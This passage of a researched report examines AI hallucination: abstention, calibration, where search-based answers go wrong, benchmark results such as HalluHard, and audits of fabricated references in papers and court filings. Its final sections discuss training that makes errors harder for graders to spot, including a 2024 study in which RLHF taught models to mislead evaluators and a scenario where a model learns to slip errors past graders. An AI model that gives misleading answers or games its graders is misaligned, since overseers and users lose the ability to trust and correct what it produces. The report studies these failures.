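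Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but refusals of answerable ones rose from 32% to 42%. Even when the components were strengthened a thousandfold, the model still answered some unanswerable questions. Leaving the model unchanged and training a small separate network to read the circuit worked better, raising the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cutting refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 13%. Models therefore refuse some answerable questions because they make poor use of internal signals about their own limits.

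The study covers questions that nobody could answer from the information available, because a document is missing or there is no definite answer. It doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when an obscure person was born.

### Do more capable models know their limits better?

Nguyen and colleagues report that larger models usually separate answerable from unanswerable questions better than smaller ones in the same family, though their main tests went up to only 14 billion parameters. They also cite large evaluations in which neither size nor longer reasoning reliably led models to abstain. More capable models do seem better at following instructions to abstain. When Hintsanen gave models 100 questions with no supporting evidence and told them to decline in such cases, GPT-4o declined all 100, while the older GPT-3.5 declined only 62.

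Without such instructions, models vary in how often they decline to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported in 2024 that the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, perhaps because reasoning helped them detect gaps in their knowledge. Yet o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined only 1% of questions. Among the most capable of the latest models, some guess often and others rarely, so training seems to matter more than ability.

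Training can also make calibration worse. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala consider this consistent with their theorem, since post-training can reduce hallucination while making calibration worse. However, their theorem is about a different kind of calibration from the one measured on multiple-choice questions.

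Deciding when to decline may be easier for a weaker model. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model that can't read Māori can decline any question in Māori, while a model that can read some has to judge whether it can answer correctly. As models learn more, they may have partial knowledge about a larger share of questions, and that is where errors are hardest to tell from correct answers.

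### Claims that nobody can grade

Training a model to decline usually requires someone to mark its answers. Jha and colleagues had an exam key, and the threshold rule needs a grader who knows which answers were wrong. No key exists for an explanation of why a campaign failed, and a human rater or another model may score a confident explanation higher than a hedged one. This is a good reason to expect models to be most overconfident about claims that have no answer key.

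The prediction is hard to test because measuring calibration requires knowing how often the claims were true. Forecasts allow a partial test because events eventually show which were right, but most judgements about past causes are never confirmed or refuted in this way.

Graders can sometimes tell that a question has no available answer, even though they couldn't mark an attempt to answer it, so a developer can reward a model for declining to say what two people agreed in a meeting without minutes. Caution may also carry over between kinds of questions. The network that Nguyen and colleagues trained to read the circuit improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two sets of questions it had not seen, although those questions also had clear labels.

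Questions that call for judgement are harder because declining to answer isn't the right response either. A manager who asks why a campaign failed wants the most likely explanation and an honest estimate of how likely it is. If the model says it is 90% sure when only 60% is justified, there is no answer key to check it against, so neither the manager nor the developer can easily correct the mistake.

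## What does search fix, and what errors does it leave?

Search fixes most errors about short facts that a web page states plainly, and it makes invented references much rarer. It does less to ensure that a source supports the claim attached to it. In a demanding test published in early 2026, the best system with search still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Its failed citations on research questions usually pointed to real works.

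### From question to citation

Retrieval augmentation gives a model documents or search results to answer from, so it doesn't have to rely on the knowledge stored in its parameters. A chatbot with web search goes through roughly six steps, and each can introduce an error. Suppose someone had asked about hot springs in north-east Tasmania while the article about Weldborough was online.

1. Form a query. The model turns the question into search terms. If it searches for "Weldborough hot springs", it will mostly find pages that mention them, whether or not they exist.
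2. Fetch. A search engine returns a list of pages with short extracts, and the system opens some of them. The page with the right answer may be behind a paywall, in a file that the system can't open or missing from the index.
3. Select. The model decides which pages to rely on, and may prefer the travel article to an official guide.
4. Read. The model picks out the relevant facts. It may overlook a qualification, or apply a sentence about Hastings to Weldborough.
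5. Write. The model composes an answer and may add a detail that none of the pages contains, such as the temperature of the water.
6. Cite. The model attaches a link to each claim, sometimes to the wrong page.

A bad query, a failed fetch or a poor choice of page can lead to a false answer even if the model faithfully reports what it read. Mistakes in reading, writing and citing cause grounding failures, in which the cited source exists but doesn't support the claim.

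These later steps go wrong even when the search succeeds. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, reports that models frequently add unsupported or contradictory statements even when they have relevant documents. The paper describes work at Vectara, a company that has tracked such errors on a leaderboard since 2023.

Search also changes what a reader has to do to find a mistake. A model without search has to produce references from memory and may invent a title, which a reader can discover by looking it up. A model with search can copy a real title and a working link, so the reader has to open the source and read it to check the claim.

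*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a false claim with a correct reference. The claim was that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and the reference was to the paper that introduced the benchmark. But that paper says the answers should not change over time. A reader who checked only the reference would have missed the error.

### Short answers and chains of lookups

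Search works best when a question has a short answer that someone has published. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5, with reasoning and web search, answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. About 3% of the test's answer key is thought to be wrong, which leaves little room for improvement.

Search also helps with longer answers if models would otherwise make many mistakes. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, five models had hallucination rates of 1.0% to 5.7% on FActScore, a test that uses biographies. In the matching chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, the rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%, though that chart includes two more models. On LongFact, which asks about well-documented concepts and objects, the best models had rates of only about 1% without browsing, so search could hardly lower them.

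The search part of Google DeepMind's FACTS suite has 1,884 questions, about half of them private, and gives every model the same search tool so that differences in results come from the models. Some questions need several lookups. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers and describes them only by nationality and Olympic record, such as the British boxer who beat Vazik Kazarian in 1960.

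A system has to identify three people and find three dates to answer this question. If each of the six lookups succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the total will be right only about 74% of the time. Someone who sees only the total would have to repeat all six lookups to check it.

Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on these questions and 35% fewer on the suite's closed-book questions. Between these two models, search improved more than recall. As Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* cautions, a company's own benchmark can favour its models, and Google could have trained the newer one for this kind of task.

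### How HalluHard tests longer conversations

Fan and colleagues wanted a test that would remain difficult for models with search. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions, which they call seed questions:

- 250 about law, such as whether a court should admit a witness's account of what a defendant said the night before an alleged assault.
- 250 about research. Half are based on papers with 5 to 30 citations and half on papers with more than 1,000.
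- 250 about medical guidelines, including those from NICE, which issues guidance for Britain's health service.
- 200 about programming in Python, Scala, R and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular method of keeping a cluster of computers in step.

After each of the first two answers, another model generated a follow-up question in the role of the user, so each conversation had three turns. Every question included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

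A system built on GPT-5-mini then judged the answers. For answers outside programming, it extracted individual claims, searched for the cited works and read relevant passages from their full text, including PDFs. It checked whether each reference was real and correct, and whether its content supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For programming answers, it marked the whole response as a hallucination if its code tried to install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

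To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three non-programming subjects and sampled up to five claims from each answer. They used all 200 programming questions. The table gives hallucination rates, rounded to whole percentages, for the two models they tested both with and without search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
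|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 34% | 36% | 45% | 33% |
| Research | 75% | 53% | 84% | 30% |
| Medical guidelines | 74% | 49% | 86% | 29% |
| Programming | 32% | 16% | 26% | 29% |
| Average | 54% | 38% | 60% | 30% |

These rates are much higher than those in OpenAI's charts, partly because HalluHard is a harder test. It counts a true statement as a hallucination if the citation is wrong, so Opus 4.5's 60% without search doesn't mean that 60% of what it wrote was false. Models without search also had to cite detailed sources from memory. The average combines rates per claim in three subjects with a rate per response in the fourth.

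In another respect, the test may be too lenient. Fan and colleagues treat retrieval errors as a separate problem and define hallucination by whether a claim has support. A statement that Weldborough has hot springs could therefore pass if it linked to the travel article.

The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 97% of the time about references and 88% of the time about content. It is accurate enough to detect the large drops in the table, but not differences of a few points.

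Without search, stronger models did better. The average rate fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 72% for the full GPT-5, and from 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60% for Opus 4.5. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the 30% that remained with search is not an estimate for today's best systems.

Errors also carried over from one turn to the next. In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates tended to rise as conversations went on, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. The model processes the whole conversation before each reply, so a false reference becomes part of its input. In programming, the hallucination rate fell in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to narrower requests, since a user who first asks for a whole program may later want only one function fixed.

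### Real sources that don't support the claim

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report the rates of reference failures and content failures separately. Many claims failed in both ways. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the rate of grounding failures, where the source is real but doesn't support the claim.

| Share of claims, research questions | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
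|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect reference | 28% | 6% | 39% | 7% |
| Real source, unsupported claim | 47% | 46% | 45% | 23% |
| Supported claim | 25% | 47% | 16% | 70% |

Search removed more than three quarters of the bad references for both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. It hardly changed GPT-5.2's grounding failures, which went from 47% of claims to 46%. It halved Opus 4.5's grounding failures, but bad references fell by a larger proportion. As a result, grounding failures rose from 63% to 88% of faulty claims for GPT-5.2, and from 54% to 76% for Opus 4.5.

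This is some of the clearest evidence that errors can become rarer and harder to notice. Both models produced far more supported claims with search. But although a reader could catch most of the bad references by looking up the title, finding a grounding failure requires reading the cited work.

Part of the problem was that the models could not open PDFs from their search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. The models could find a paper's title and perhaps its abstract, but often not the page with the detail they needed. A better file reader would help.

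Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT, which more often retrieved research papers. Fan and colleagues think this difference in sources probably explains the difference in grounding failures. If so, Opus 4.5's lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that it read research more carefully. Encyclopedias are easier to summarise than research papers and easier for readers to check, but they may leave out detail that a specialist wants.

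Before models could search, rare facts caused a similar imbalance. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to cite a paper without learning what it found, because the title is repeated far more often than the findings. They found a parallel in programming, where models misused functions more often than they named packages that don't exist.

### Why search didn't always help

Search made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 on law or to Opus 4.5 on programming. Their confabulation rates were two and three points higher with search, respectively, but gaps that small could easily be due to chance. When Fan and colleagues varied GPT-5.2's reasoning effort on the legal questions without search, its rate was 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. That eight-point range is larger than either gap, so the gaps are not good evidence that search made the models worse.

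The legal questions may also have needed search less. Many came from bar exams or resembled them, and the question about the witness depends on a well-known rule of evidence. A model can learn such a rule from many textbooks. The difficulty lies in applying it to the facts, which the model still has to do after a search finds the rule. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate on law was less than half its rate on research, which fits this explanation.

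In *Hallucination-free?*, first released in 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, even though the tools search legal databases before they answer. Companies that sell such tools had earlier presented retrieval as a way to avoid hallucination. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if its sources didn't support it.

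HalluHard took 200 of its 250 legal questions from the Stanford study. With search, the hallucination rate on the legal set was 33% for Opus 4.5 and 36% for GPT-5.2. These rates don't show whether accuracy has improved since 2024, because HalluHard counts individual claims over three turns, while the Stanford study counted answers. HalluHard also tested general chatbots with web search rather than specialist tools with a legal database. The 2024 figures are too old to describe the products that lawyers use now.

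### Obscure subjects and invented ones

Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions to test when models guess and when they decline to answer. Some questions named paintings or research papers that the researchers had made up. Others used the same wording but named real, little-known works, such as paintings by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The rest asked about extremely obscure or fabricated facts in geography, history and science.

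Models tended to decline to answer when the work was invented, but often answered wrongly when it was real and obscure. The pattern was similar for art and research. Fan and colleagues think that an invented title gives a model no basis for an answer, while an obscure real one has left enough traces in the training data to suggest an answer but not enough to get it right. The "known entity" signal that Anthropic found in Claude could produce the same result.

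Dasu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, because their models readily explained how to use software packages that don't exist. But those requests assumed that the package existed, whereas a model can more easily say it doesn't know a painting when the question about it is short and direct.

Reasoning before answering led GPT-5.2 to decline more often, especially on obscure subjects, but had the opposite effect on DeepSeek's models.

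The experiment suggests that a model might fail to search when it should. Many chatbots decide for themselves whether to look something up. If a slightly familiar name makes a model more likely to answer, it might also make the model less likely to search, even though a search would often find the answer. Developers could avoid this by having the model search for every specific fact, but answers would be slower and more expensive.

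### Few pages, wrong pages and old pages

Search can only find what someone has published. If only one page covers a subject, a model has nothing to compare it with and will repeat its mistakes. Fan and colleagues regard niche facts as inherently difficult because new ones keep appearing. This is a bigger problem for training than for search, which can find a new fact as soon as a reliable page includes it.

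When sources disagree, a model has to judge which to trust or tell the user about the disagreement. Agreement among several pages is weak evidence if they all copied the claim from one place. Even one bad page can mislead a model, as with the April Fool's story about microscopic bees. AI-generated websites make this worse, because a model may use another model's confabulation as a source. Checking the cited link won't expose these errors, because the source does contain the claim.

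Search can still leave errors about recent changes, even when many pages cover the subject. Older pages about a rule or a benefit often outnumber those that describe the latest version, and early news reports may need correction. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and scored them for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

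The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented old information as current or failed to recognise that a policy or figure had changed. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The charity also found that some chatbots attributed their claims more openly than others, and it noted a few inconsistencies.

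Full Fact's sample of questions is too small to give a general error rate, but it includes a kind of mistake that short trivia tests mostly miss. An answer that describes the English rules correctly can mislead someone in Scotland, and a link to an official page about England would seem to confirm it. The reader will notice the mistake only if they know that the rules differ. An outdated figure may also match its source and still be wrong today.

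Claims that combine several sources are even harder to check. For example, a model might write, "The campaign failed because it launched two months after its main competitor." Search might find both launch dates and the sales figures, and the model could cite all three correctly, but none of these sources would show that the delay caused the failure.

HalluHard includes questions that require synthesis, such as how statistical methods for survival times handle patients whose outcomes are unknown. Its judge divides each answer into claims and checks them one by one. This works well for statements about a particular method, but it could miss a faulty conclusion drawn from supported statements.

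### What a citation is worth to a reader

A citation makes a claim easier to check, even when the claim turns out to be wrong. The reader can go straight to the relevant passage instead of having to work out where the answer might be, find a suitable source and search it. For an opening time or a drug dose in a published guideline, checking might take less than a minute.

Search can help even readers who never open the source. Suppose a reader checks only that each cited work exists with the right title and authors, and discards any claim that fails. On HalluHard's research questions, search would reduce the share of remaining claims that are unsupported from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5. The reader would still miss most grounding failures.

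A full check can still take a long time. The two postgraduate students who annotated HalluHard's research answers needed about ten hours for ten responses, because they had to understand the papers before they could judge the claims. Few people who use a chatbot to save time will spend an hour checking each answer. Even after that work, the students disagreed in 7.5% of cases about whether the content supported the claim.

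More precise citations would reduce that work. A link to a 40-page paper leaves the reader to find the right paragraph, whereas an exact quotation lets the reader search for the words. If the words aren't there, the mistake is obvious. Otherwise, the reader still has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim in context, but only has to read a few sentences to do so.

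## What happened to invented references in papers and court filings?

Invented references became more common in published papers through 2025 and into early 2026, even though the best models now rarely produce them. Court cases involving AI-invented material also rose steeply, but the number recorded each quarter has fallen during 2026. References are the best-measured kind of confabulation in everyday use because software can check whether the works cited in millions of papers exist.

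### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, a library of peer-reviewed articles, and from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before journals review it. The audit looked only for titles that don't exist:

1. Software searched for each title in an index built from two large research catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of them.
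2. GPT-4o mini removed references that weren't to academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. A second search with cleaned-up titles reduced this to 1.54%.
4. The researchers looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Those they still couldn't verify counted as unmatched.

Some references failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of odd formatting or gaps in the catalogues. That share was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated it as the ordinary error rate and attributed only the later excess to AI. If 10 references in 1,000 used to fail and 14 fail now, they would estimate that models invented 4 in 1,000, but they couldn't tell which 4.

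| Collection, August 2025 | Estimated share of references invented | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, whose articles had been through peer review.

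Rates of invented references were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and in papers by small teams. On arXiv, the last-named authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than the last-named authors on comparable papers. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), which is evidence that language models caused much of the excess.

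Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Small numbers of fakes are hard to find by spot checks. If one reference in a list of 50 is fake, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

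### How many are there really?

An audit published in *The Lancet* found a much lower rate of fabricated references than the estimate for PubMed Central, which is about one in 370 for August 2025. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz and colleagues checked 125.6 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers and identified 4,046 fabricated ones, in 2,810 papers. Their figures imply that about one biomedical reference in 16,000 was fake in 2025.

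The methods differ in ways that could explain much of this gap. Topaz and colleagues counted individual fabrications, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess, which includes anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022. Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, and one of their rules could indeed hide fakes. They accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fake that several authors had copied would pass. Still, the gap is about fortyfold, so the total of 146,932 is much less certain than the upward trend, which appears in both audits.

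*Nature* tried a third method with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. The software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn from five large publishers, by how suspicious their references looked (Naddaf and Quill, 2026, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*). *Nature*'s journalists checked the top 100 by hand. In 65 they found at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, in 22 the suspicious references were genuine, and the other 13 were unclear. If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the year's roughly 7 million scholarly publications contain an invalid reference. The true share in the sample could be higher, because the software also rated a few hundred unchecked publications as having some risk of invented references.

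### What moderators and editors catch

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. The moderators don't check reference lists systematically, but the papers they reject for other faults contain several times as many invented references as those they accept. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

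Journals look more effective at keeping out fake references in Naddaf and Quill's report than in the bioRxiv comparison. Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problem references when it screens submissions as when it checks published work. An editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references. The two findings are compatible because the bioRxiv comparison includes only papers that journals went on to publish. A journal can keep out many fake references by rejecting whole papers and still miss most of those in the papers it accepts.

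### Court cases and a withdrawn report

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material. He normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on such material, but the list has a few cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge didn't write about.

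Charlotin's list of hallucinations in legal filings had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). There were 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the total large.

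At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, but these counts will probably grow. Vaquill, a legal data company, noted that the list held 2,184 cases on 10 October. Charlotin added 150 in the next six weeks, and at least 33 of those were from earlier quarters, because only 117 cases date from the fourth. Late additions could reverse some of the modest fall between the first and third quarters. The fall in the fourth is larger, so they are less likely to explain it.

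British cases of invented references show no clear decline. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), the barrister Matthew Lee counted 100 confirmed and suspected cases by 28 October, up from 76 on 3 September. A senior Crown prosecutor recently cited a case that doesn't exist. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes *The Guardian* as understanding that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, which suggests that people can now pick up fake references without opening a chatbot.

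Consultancies have had the same trouble. In October 2025 KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* says that GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, examined the report's 45 references in June 2026 and found that only five accurately pointed to real sources. Several organisations, including the bank UBS and Britain's health service, also said that the report's claims about their own use of AI were untrue or misleading, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*. KPMG withdrew the report. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), nobody has confirmed which AI system was involved or how much of the report it produced.

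### How totals can rise while models improve

The number of invented references in print depends on more than the model:

Invented references in print = references taken from models × share invented × share that nobody removes.

If the share of references that models invent falls by 80% but people take ten times as many references from them, the number of invented references doubles. Queen and Zou's finding that recent models rarely fabricate citations concerns only that share.

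*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. But American cases involving lawyers rose much faster, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026, according to Vaquill's count. A one-fifth increase in users can't explain that growth, though existing users may also have relied on AI more often.

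Older and smaller models are probably another source of invented references, especially when used without search. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models for references from memory and looked for each in two catalogues. They could confirm 38% of those from a version of Claude Sonnet, 24% from GPT-4o and under 10% from two small open models. When they asked for works from recent years, the figures fell to 12% for Claude and 2% or less for the rest. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models also did worse on recent works, inventing 28% of references to works from 2000 but 99% of those from 2025. Researchers often need recent work, which models without search have the least information about.

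Court records can't show how much of the problem comes from such models. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people caught had mostly used chatbots, but the records seldom identify which one. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About half of those mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. The records also don't show who was using a free version.

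Publication delays matter most for the evidence from 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Nearly all of those last papers must have been written in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) reports three confirmed invented references in a computing-education conference's 2025 papers and 17 in its 2026 papers, nearly all of which were probably also written in 2025. Its data come from 1 April 2026. These are the latest academic counts, and they are too early to show the effect of models released later in 2026.

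Publication delay can't fully explain the trend in papers, because preprints appear soon after they are finished and the rate of invented references on arXiv was still rising in August 2025. Better detection can't explain it either, because each audit applied the same method to every year. But better detection could have raised the court figures, as judges and opposing lawyers learned to look for fake cases. The recent fall in court cases with invented references is also hard to attribute to better models alone, because lawyers who have read about the fines may now check their citations before filing.

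Search can also bring invented references back. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay points out that references to nonexistent works were on the web before chatbots, and models that search the web can pick them up. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of invented works listed in Google Scholar because papers had cited them. Someone who looks up such a title may find an entry and conclude that the work exists.

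### Have the errors changed form?

Naddaf and Quill report that AI often assembles faulty references from pieces of real ones. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, found that a paper in a dental journal cited something resembling one of his preprints, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal and gave a digital identifier that didn't lead to the preprint. An author of the dental paper traced the reference to a language model's suggestion, and the journal corrected it.

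Researchers differ on when a garbled reference counts as an invented one. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a fluent rewording of a real title as a hallucination if no publication has that exact or standard title, whereas the 111-million-reference audit allowed small differences in wording. A change in the form of errors could therefore look like a fall in invented references in one study and no change in another.

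Wrong details were already common in older models' references. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references. Nearly 20% (about 35) were fabricated, and 45% of the rest (about 63) cited real works but contained errors, often in the digital identifier.

Some studies of published papers count both invented references and real ones with wrong details. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) looked for missing titles at computer-science conferences and also flagged references in which more than half the authors were wrong. Denny and colleagues' count of 17 combines invented titles with real titles given to the wrong people. But they also show why wrong details are weak evidence of AI use. Of 828 references with apparent author errors, 229 were correct in the paper itself and wrong only in the publisher's database. Another 225 had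 faulty author lists, but most of these left someone out, a mistake people made long before chatbots.

These audits don't test whether real sources support the claims they are cited for. Zhao, Wang and colleagues say unsupported claims with real citations are more common than invented titles and harder to detect, though they didn't measure them. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from specialised academic search tools and found that the tools almost never invent references. The remaining problems he lists are small errors in details and real papers cited for claims they don't support. The second problem matches the grounding failures that benchmarks find when models use search.

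Courts have seen both invented and misrepresented cases from the start. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made fake citations famous, lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Social Science Space (2026) found that fabricated citations were still the most frequent type of error in incidents up to December 2025, and that misrepresented precedents were also common.

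Removing obvious fakes from a court filing can leave its false claims in place. In an Oregon case described by Vaquill, lawyers deleted invented cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported, which the court called a coverup. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who, in 2026, removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false legal claims. Someone who checked only whether the citations existed would have found less wrong with either filing after the edit than before.

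No one has published yearly figures on how often papers or court filings cite real works for things they don't say, so it is plausible but unproven that this error is replacing invented references. People also misrepresented sources before they had chatbots, so the figures would need to start before 2022 to show what AI has changed. Charlotin's list could provide some of them for the courts, since its entries are dated and distinguish fabricated cases from misrepresented ones. It would still miss many misrepresentations, which are harder to spot than fake cases.

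## Do people miss the errors that remain?

People often accept a wrong answer when they have only a few minutes to check it, and some training methods make a model's wrong answers more convincing. The main experiments on this question are from 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. Specialists who closely examined recent models' research found serious faults, but these were mostly misleading omissions and poor judgement rather than confabulation.

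### What checking leaves behind

Graders correct a model during training and reviewers correct its output afterwards, but both can correct only the errors they notice. The errors that remain are therefore more likely to be the kind people miss, even if nothing in the training encourages the model to hide its mistakes.

In a hypothetical case, a model makes 1,000 errors, of which 500 are easy to spot and 500 are hard. A grader catches 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, leaving 50 easy errors and 400 hard ones. The total falls from 1,000 to 450, but the share that is hard to spot rises from 50% to 89%.

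More generally, if a grader catches a share *e* of *E* easy errors and a share *h* of *H* hard ones,

Hard share afterwards = *H*(1 − *h*) / (*H*(1 − *h*) + *E*(1 − *e*)).

Each round of checking multiplies the ratio of hard errors to easy ones by (1 − *h*) / (1 − *e*), which is 8 here. A second round with the same catch rates would leave 5 easy errors and 320 hard ones, so 98% of the remaining errors would be hard. But it would remove only 125 errors, compared with 550 in the first round. It would perhaps remove even fewer, because a grader who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error will probably miss it again, although one who missed it through inattention may catch it next time.

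Checking of this kind never adds errors, and the invented output contains 100 fewer hard errors after the first round, but it distorts a user's sense of how many errors are left. A user exactly as good as the grader at spotting errors would notice 550 of the original 1,000 errors but only 125 of the remaining 450. The number of errors noticed falls by 77% while the true number falls by 55%, so the model seems to have improved more than it has.

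Users' impressions are weak evidence about the errors that remain. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reports after early use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that its weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and have become harder to describe. An experienced user could form that impression either because the model rarely confabulates or because they don't notice when it does.

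### When accuracy carries over

A reviewer who deletes a false sentence fixes only that sentence, but training changes the model's weights, so correcting its answer to one question can affect its answers to others. A model might learn from checkable questions to decline to answer when it is unsure, or to reread a document before summarising it, and keep doing so where nobody can check. The table extends the invented case.

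| Invented scenario | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Training removes only the errors that the grader catches | 50 | 400 | 89% |
| It also halves the remaining hard errors | 50 | 200 | 80% |
| It also removes seven eighths of them | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| The model learns to get every hard error past the grader | 50 | 500 | 91% |

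The share of errors that are hard to spot will rise unless carry-over is almost complete. But the number of errors matters more to users than the mix, and halving the number of hard-to-spot errors would be a big improvement even if they made up 80% of the errors that remained.

Some indirect evidence supports carry-over. The small network that Nguyen and colleagues trained to recognise unanswerable questions also helped on question sets it had not seen. In the programming tests by Dasu and colleagues, the errors that fell faster with model size were mostly those that are harder to notice, though textbook coverage may explain this instead. But carry-over is not guaranteed, since models trained with more computation were less honest under pressure in the tests by Ren and colleagues.

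A direct test would have experts grade a model before and after it is trained on questions with an answer key, using kinds of claims that the training didn't cover. The experts would need a lot of time to grade reliably, which makes the test expensive and is also why these claims are hard to check.

### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common way to train a chatbot. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. This method rewards true answers only as far as raters can recognise them. If a neat statistic persuades raters, the model can score well by inventing one.

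In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens when nobody tries to make a model deceptive. They used two tasks with known answers and 7-billion-parameter models.

In the reading task (QuALITY), a model built on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes with the passage and the argument. They were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. In the programming task (APPS), a model built on DeepSeek-Coder wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code.

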